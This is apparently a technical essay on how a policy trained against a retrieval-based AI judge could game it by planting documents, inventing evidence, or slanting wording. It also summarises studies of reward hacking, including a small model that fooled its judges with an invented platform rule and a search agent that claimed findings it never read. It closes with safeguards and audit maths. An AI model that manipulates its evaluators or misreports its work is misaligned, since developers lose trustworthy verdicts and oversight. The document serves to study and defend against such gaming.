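A planted page with the line "the new roundabout is a success" raises the score of every attempt that recommended a roundabout. If all eight did, planting it gives the writer no advantage. If the effort of writing the page also lowers the writer's score by 0.05, the writer's advantage is about −0.04, and training discourages planting. A page that praises a detail found only in the writer's answer gives the writer the full advantage of 0.2625.

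The advantage also depends on when the judge scores each attempt. If it scores each one as soon as it finishes, a document planted by the fourth attempt raises the scores of that attempt and the four after it. The fourth attempt's advantage is then 0.3 × (1 − 5/8), or about 0.11.

Some versions of the method also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the other seven scores are identical, the writer's advantage is then √7, or about 2.6, however small the benefit. A document that adds 0.03 to the score would be reinforced as strongly as one that adds 0.3. Real scores vary more than this, which weakens the effect.

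Other training methods rank attempts instead of scoring them separately. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that compares 16 attempts in a ring, each with its two neighbours. A document that helped all 16 equally would not change the ranking, but one that helped a single attempt could still raise that attempt's rank.

A shared store does not affect the routes that require no planting. Invented evidence inside an answer helps only that answer, so it always earns the full advantage. If two of the eight attempts give an answer that a wrong document already supports, each gains 0.3 × (1 − 2/8), or 0.225. These behaviours are also easier for training to find, because training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes does. A policy chooses its words and claims in every attempt but may never post a web page.

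### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers competition between attempts by one policy, but developers also choose between models. Suppose model A deserves a score of 0.4 and model B deserves 0.5, and each has its own document store. If model A has planted documents that add 0.3 to its score, the developer sees 0.7 against 0.5 and keeps the worse model. If the models share a store and the planted documents add 0.3 to both scores, the developer sees 0.7 against 0.8 and keeps the better model.

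Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that selection can encourage behaviour that ordinary training ignores. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. Of the four routes, only writing to the store fits this definition, because the others do not change what later searches return.

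In one of their tests, a simple learner repeatedly chose between two actions. Choosing "cooperate" lowered its reward by 0.5 immediately but raised it by 1 in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its current-round reward, so it should never have cooperated, and with a standard training method it almost never did. They then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large groups, the learners often came to cooperate. Planting a document that helps only in later tasks has the same structure, because the policy gives up reward now for a benefit later.

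Cooperation also arose without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a different learning method, converged to cooperating 80% to 90% of the time because it did not separate the effect of its current action from that of its previous one.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to the next learner to arrive. As with the shared store, a benefit that rivals receive gives no relative advantage. Moving learners worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. All of these learners were far smaller than a language model.

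A policy that plans ahead could also plant a document even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. It would need to know roughly how the judge works and expect the document to improve its verdict. It would still have a reason to plant the document in a shared store, because its own score would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 even if every other attempt gained as much. Everitt and colleagues thought that the agents of their time mostly lacked the ability to tamper in serious ways, but expected the problem to grow as agents improved.

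Finally, a policy may carry over habits from other training. An agent that has learned to end each job with a note saying everything went well may leave such notes in a folder that a judge later searches. If the notes help every attempt equally, their advantage is zero, so training against this judge would neither strengthen nor remove the habit.

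## Has training produced such gaming, and what would prevent it?

Researchers could test whether training teaches a policy to plant documents by letting it write to a store that its judge searches and measuring whether planted documents become more common during training. Several training experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this test, but none let the policy write to anything its judge retrieved. In some, policies learned to fool their judges in other ways, which makes planting more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

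### A small policy that fooled larger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small policies against judges that scored each answer from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained the judges on scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and later used that model to check the policies.

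Policies trained against non-reasoning judges came to earn nearly full marks from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with gpt-oss-120b too, but when the researchers read the answers of one such policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to fool both its training judge and gpt-oss-120b. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, cited an invented platform rule against writing essays, added a marker suggesting that the response was over, and then praised its own refusal. It used the same approach in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected.

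The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative-writing tasks. Rewriting the prompt for gpt-oss-120b to target the trick did not stop it from working.

Of the four routes by which a policy could affect its judge's evidence, only this one needs no retrieval, because the policy puts the invented rule in its answer. A judge with web access could look up the platform's real rules, but only if it judged the quotation doubtful enough to check.

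The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how policies trained against them would turn out. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did. Yet the policies trained against the larger judge scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b, and the policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b had trained against the smaller one.

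### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. A model answered the problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on the verdicts. A hidden check then compared its final answers with the correct ones. For Qwen3-4B, training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

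Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first. That left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy A is:

gap = (1 − A) × F − A × M

F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M is the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap cannot exceed 1 − A, so a policy that is usually right can gain little by fooling its judge. When the models could reason first, their accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. A policy that advises on unusual actions is probably wrong more often, so it has more to gain.

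Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise, so one training run without gaming is weak evidence that the next will also be without it.

The judge's verdicts caused the inflation, since the gap barely changed when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead. Selection can also cause inflation without any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of a set of programming problems and let a judge pick the best. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the program it picked from 16.

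### Which trick does training find first?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which ones training would exploit. Their judges checked a policy's answers to mathematics problems against the correct answers. They studied 14 types of trick, such as answering with a single "{" or the words "Thought process:", which some judges accept as correct.

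Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated each trick's exposure before training:

exposure = N × p × F

N is the number of answers in each training step (256 in these runs), p is the share of answers that use the trick, and F is the share of those that the judge accepts. Policies exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first trick they exploited always had the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs, and the trick that the policy used most often was exploited first in only two.

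The researchers had added these tricks to the policy's earlier training data to make them common enough to study. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them. Three control runs without the added tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which available trick a policy will exploit first, but not that an ordinary policy would have found one.

The formula suggests that planting would emerge slowly. Suppose a policy plants a useful page in one of every 10,000 attempts, and the judge rewards 80% of those attempts because of it. The exposure is 256 × 0.0001 × 0.8, or about 0.02 rewarded attempts per step. If the policy also slants its wording in 5% of attempts, and the judge rewards 20% of those because of the slant, the exposure for slanted wording is 2.56. In the main runs, tricks took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded answers. At a constant rate,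 slanted wording would reach 234 in about 90 steps, and planting in more than 11,000. But an agent that routinely saves notes or publishes pages would start with a much higher p.

A trick that spreads slowly at first can still become the dominant one. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two tricks, one that the policy used more often and another that the judge accepted more often. The first took hold earlier in all four runs, but the second had replaced it by step 300 in three of them. Planting documents could spread the same way if it rarely occurs but nearly always works.

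Policies used tricks only on hard problems. Few honest answers earned a reward there, so an accepted trick stood out more from the other attempts.

### Rewards that depend on documents

None of those judges looked anything up. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, came closer by retraining five published methods, some of which check a model's claims against documents. The main part of the reward in one method, FactGRPO, is:

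S / (1 + T)

T is the number of claims in an answer, and S is the number that the evidence supports. A supported claim counts even if it has nothing to do with the question. If an answer about the town's roundabout makes eight claims and the evidence supports four, it scores 4/9, or 0.44. Adding eight well-documented facts about the history of roundabouts raises the score to 12/17, or 0.71.

Amatya and colleagues confirmed that answers with more of these irrelevant claims received higher rewards. They call this reward hacking, but their results don't show that training taught the policy to do it. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies written by FactGRPO's policy, and at least as often in biographies from other methods that produce long answers. The researchers also gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its original training, and its reward did not rise during that time.

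A search agent can also learn to search without using the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in agents rewarded for correctly formatted tool calls and correct final answers. With several tools available, one agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. In one example, the researchers replaced a search result with the single word "content", and the agent still claimed in its reasoning that it had found the information.

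To address this problem in the policy's own searches, Ma and colleagues make the policy name the documents it used, and a judge scores how well these support the answer. The policy therefore chooses what the judge reads and could leave out documents that contradict its answer. A second reward, for matching a known correct answer, limits this risk and counts for more as the policy improves. A judge of the roundabout would have no known answer to check against.

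### Evidence on the other side

Training against a judge can also bring real improvement. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a passage and a weighted list of marking criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, received only the question, while the judge also received the passage and the criteria. Training raised the policy's average score on new questions from 26.1% to 71.7%.

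The same judge gave those scores, so Bhattarai and colleagues accept that some of the gain may come from gaming it. But the policy also improved on four outside tests with fixed correct answers, where gaming the judge does not help. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy rose from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 34%. On two mathematics tests, it rose by 1 to 3 points. These results come from a single training run.

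Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained policies to do well in simulated institutions, such as markets with financial regulations, and used a language model to simulate the consequences of each plan. To check whether the policy was exploiting the simulator's quirks, they showed the policy 441 pairs of plans and asked it which plan in each pair would score higher, but it could not reliably tell.

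The result suggests that the policy was not planning around the simulator, but a policy can learn from verdicts without predicting them. In the same experiment, training also rediscovered 61% of a set of loopholes that real regulators later closed, without any instruction to look for them.

### What each safeguard closes

Developers can protect a judge in several ways, but each measure covers only some of the routes.

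| Safeguard | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the store before training | Planting during training | Errors already in the store, invented evidence in answers |
| Give the policy no write access | Direct planting in the store, shared files or the judge's memory | Pages that people write on the policy's advice |
| Choose the evidence without using the policy's answer, and keep it hidden | Wording that steers the search, answers tailored to known documents | Mistakes in the evidence that the policy learns from repeated verdicts |
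| Add a second judge with a different store | Errors and planted pages found in only one store | Tricks that fool both judges |
| Log the documents behind each verdict | Nothing directly, but a developer can trace a bad verdict to its source | Gaming that leaves no suspicious document |
| Test with known planted documents | Nothing directly, but a developer learns how often they change verdicts | Attacks that the tests do not include |

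Removing write access is simple for a policy that only answers questions, but harder for an agent whose job includes publishing pages. For such an agent, the developer can exclude from the judge's searches everything the agent's accounts have written.

Keeping the evidence hidden matters because a system can gain a lot from knowing what the judge will look for. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Crucible, a system they built by hand to write reports with citations. The test involved no training. A judge checked whether each report covered a list of facts chosen by human assessors and whether the sources supported its sentences. When Crucible had both the list and the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. Dietz and colleagues compared one of these reports with a version written without this knowledge and could not agree on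 which contained more relevant facts.

Bhattarai and colleagues' set-up is a good model for hiding evidence. Each question has a fixed passage, so the policy's wording can't change which passage the judge reads. A judge that has to search can get part of this protection by using the user's question as its query, as Badshah and colleagues' judge does.

The judge can also reach its own conclusion before it considers the policy's answer. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute each solution accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. In the roundabout example, the judge would search, write down whether collisions had fallen, and then compare its finding with the policy's claim.

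Having the judge answer the question before it reads the policy's answer works only if the judge can find the right answer by itself. On programming problems, answering first made the weakest of Zhou's judges slightly easier to fool. Answering first also gives little protection against planted documents, because a policy that wrote the documents the judge consults has already influenced the judge's own answer.

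A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Zhou combined judges from three model families and accepted an answer only when all three did, but the panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. A fourth judge, not used in training, then accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. None of these judges had documents, so judges with separate document stores might share fewer mistakes. The second judge's verdicts should still stay out of the reward, so that training does not optimize against them directly.

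Two judges that use different document stores will also disagree when nobody is gaming them. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for methods that write long answers. A developer should therefore measure how often the two judges disagree before training, and investigate if that rate rises.

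Logs are most useful when they let the developer repeat a verdict. They should include the query, a saved copy of each document, its author and the date it first appeared. The developer can then remove one document at a time and see whether the verdict changes. If many favourable verdicts depend on pages that first appeared after training began, the developer should find out who wrote those pages.

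### The cost of freezing the store

A frozen store becomes less accurate every month. Suppose 2% of the facts a judge needs change each month. After six months, about 11% of the store will be out of date. If the judge follows the store, it will mark a policy's current answers wrong on about 110 of 1,000 questions.

A store frozen in January 2025 would contain the council's provisional collision report but not the revised one, so the judge would rule against the roundabout every time the question came up. Setting the as-of date to the day of the freeze would make clear what the verdict covers, but would not correct the provisional figure.

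A compromise is to keep the store fixed during each round of training and update it between rounds. A document planted during one round can't raise the score of the attempt that planted it, but it could still help the policy in the next round if nobody notices it during the update. Before using the new version, the developer can have the judge score a sample of old answers with both versions and inspect every verdict that changes. The developer should also check new documents most carefully when they support answers that the policy often gives.

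### How many test claims does an audit need?

Suppose a developer will tolerate planted documents flipping 5% of a judge's correct verdicts, but wants to know if the true rate is 10%. The developer collects claims that the judge gets right, adds a planted document for each one to a copy of the store, and counts how many verdicts flip. The usual formula for the number of claims is:

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

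Here p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.10. Setting z_α to 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rate is 5%. Setting z_β to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of raising the alarm when the true rate is 10%. This gives:

n = [1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300]² / 0.05² ≈ 149

The formula is an approximation, and the number of flips has to be a whole number. The exact chances are:

| Test claims | Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is 5% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 10% |
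|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 flips | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 flips | 2.8% | 55% |
| 150 | 13 flips | 3.9% | 75% |
| 200 | 16 flips | 4.4% | 86% |

About 200 claims are therefore enough for a reasonably reliable test, while a test with 50 would usually miss a flip rate twice the developer's limit.

Comparing two measured rates takes more claims because both are uncertain. To detect a rise in the flip rate from 5% to 10% between two training rounds, with the same error rates as in the formula, the developer needs about 343 claims per round if the rounds use separate sets of claims.

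These numbers assume that the claims are independent of each other. If the 200 claims consist of five about each of 40 roundabouts, one weakness in the judge may flip all five verdicts about the same place. With m claims per group and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of claims is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.25, the 200 claims provide only as much information as 100 independent ones.

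Some verdicts also change between runs by chance. To correct for this, the developer can run the same claims with a harmless document in place of each planted one, and subtract the resulting flip rate from the flip rate with planted documents.

The result applies only to the kinds of document in the test. The exposure formula can help the developer choose which kinds to test, and text from the policy's own answers, notes and web posts is a good first choice.
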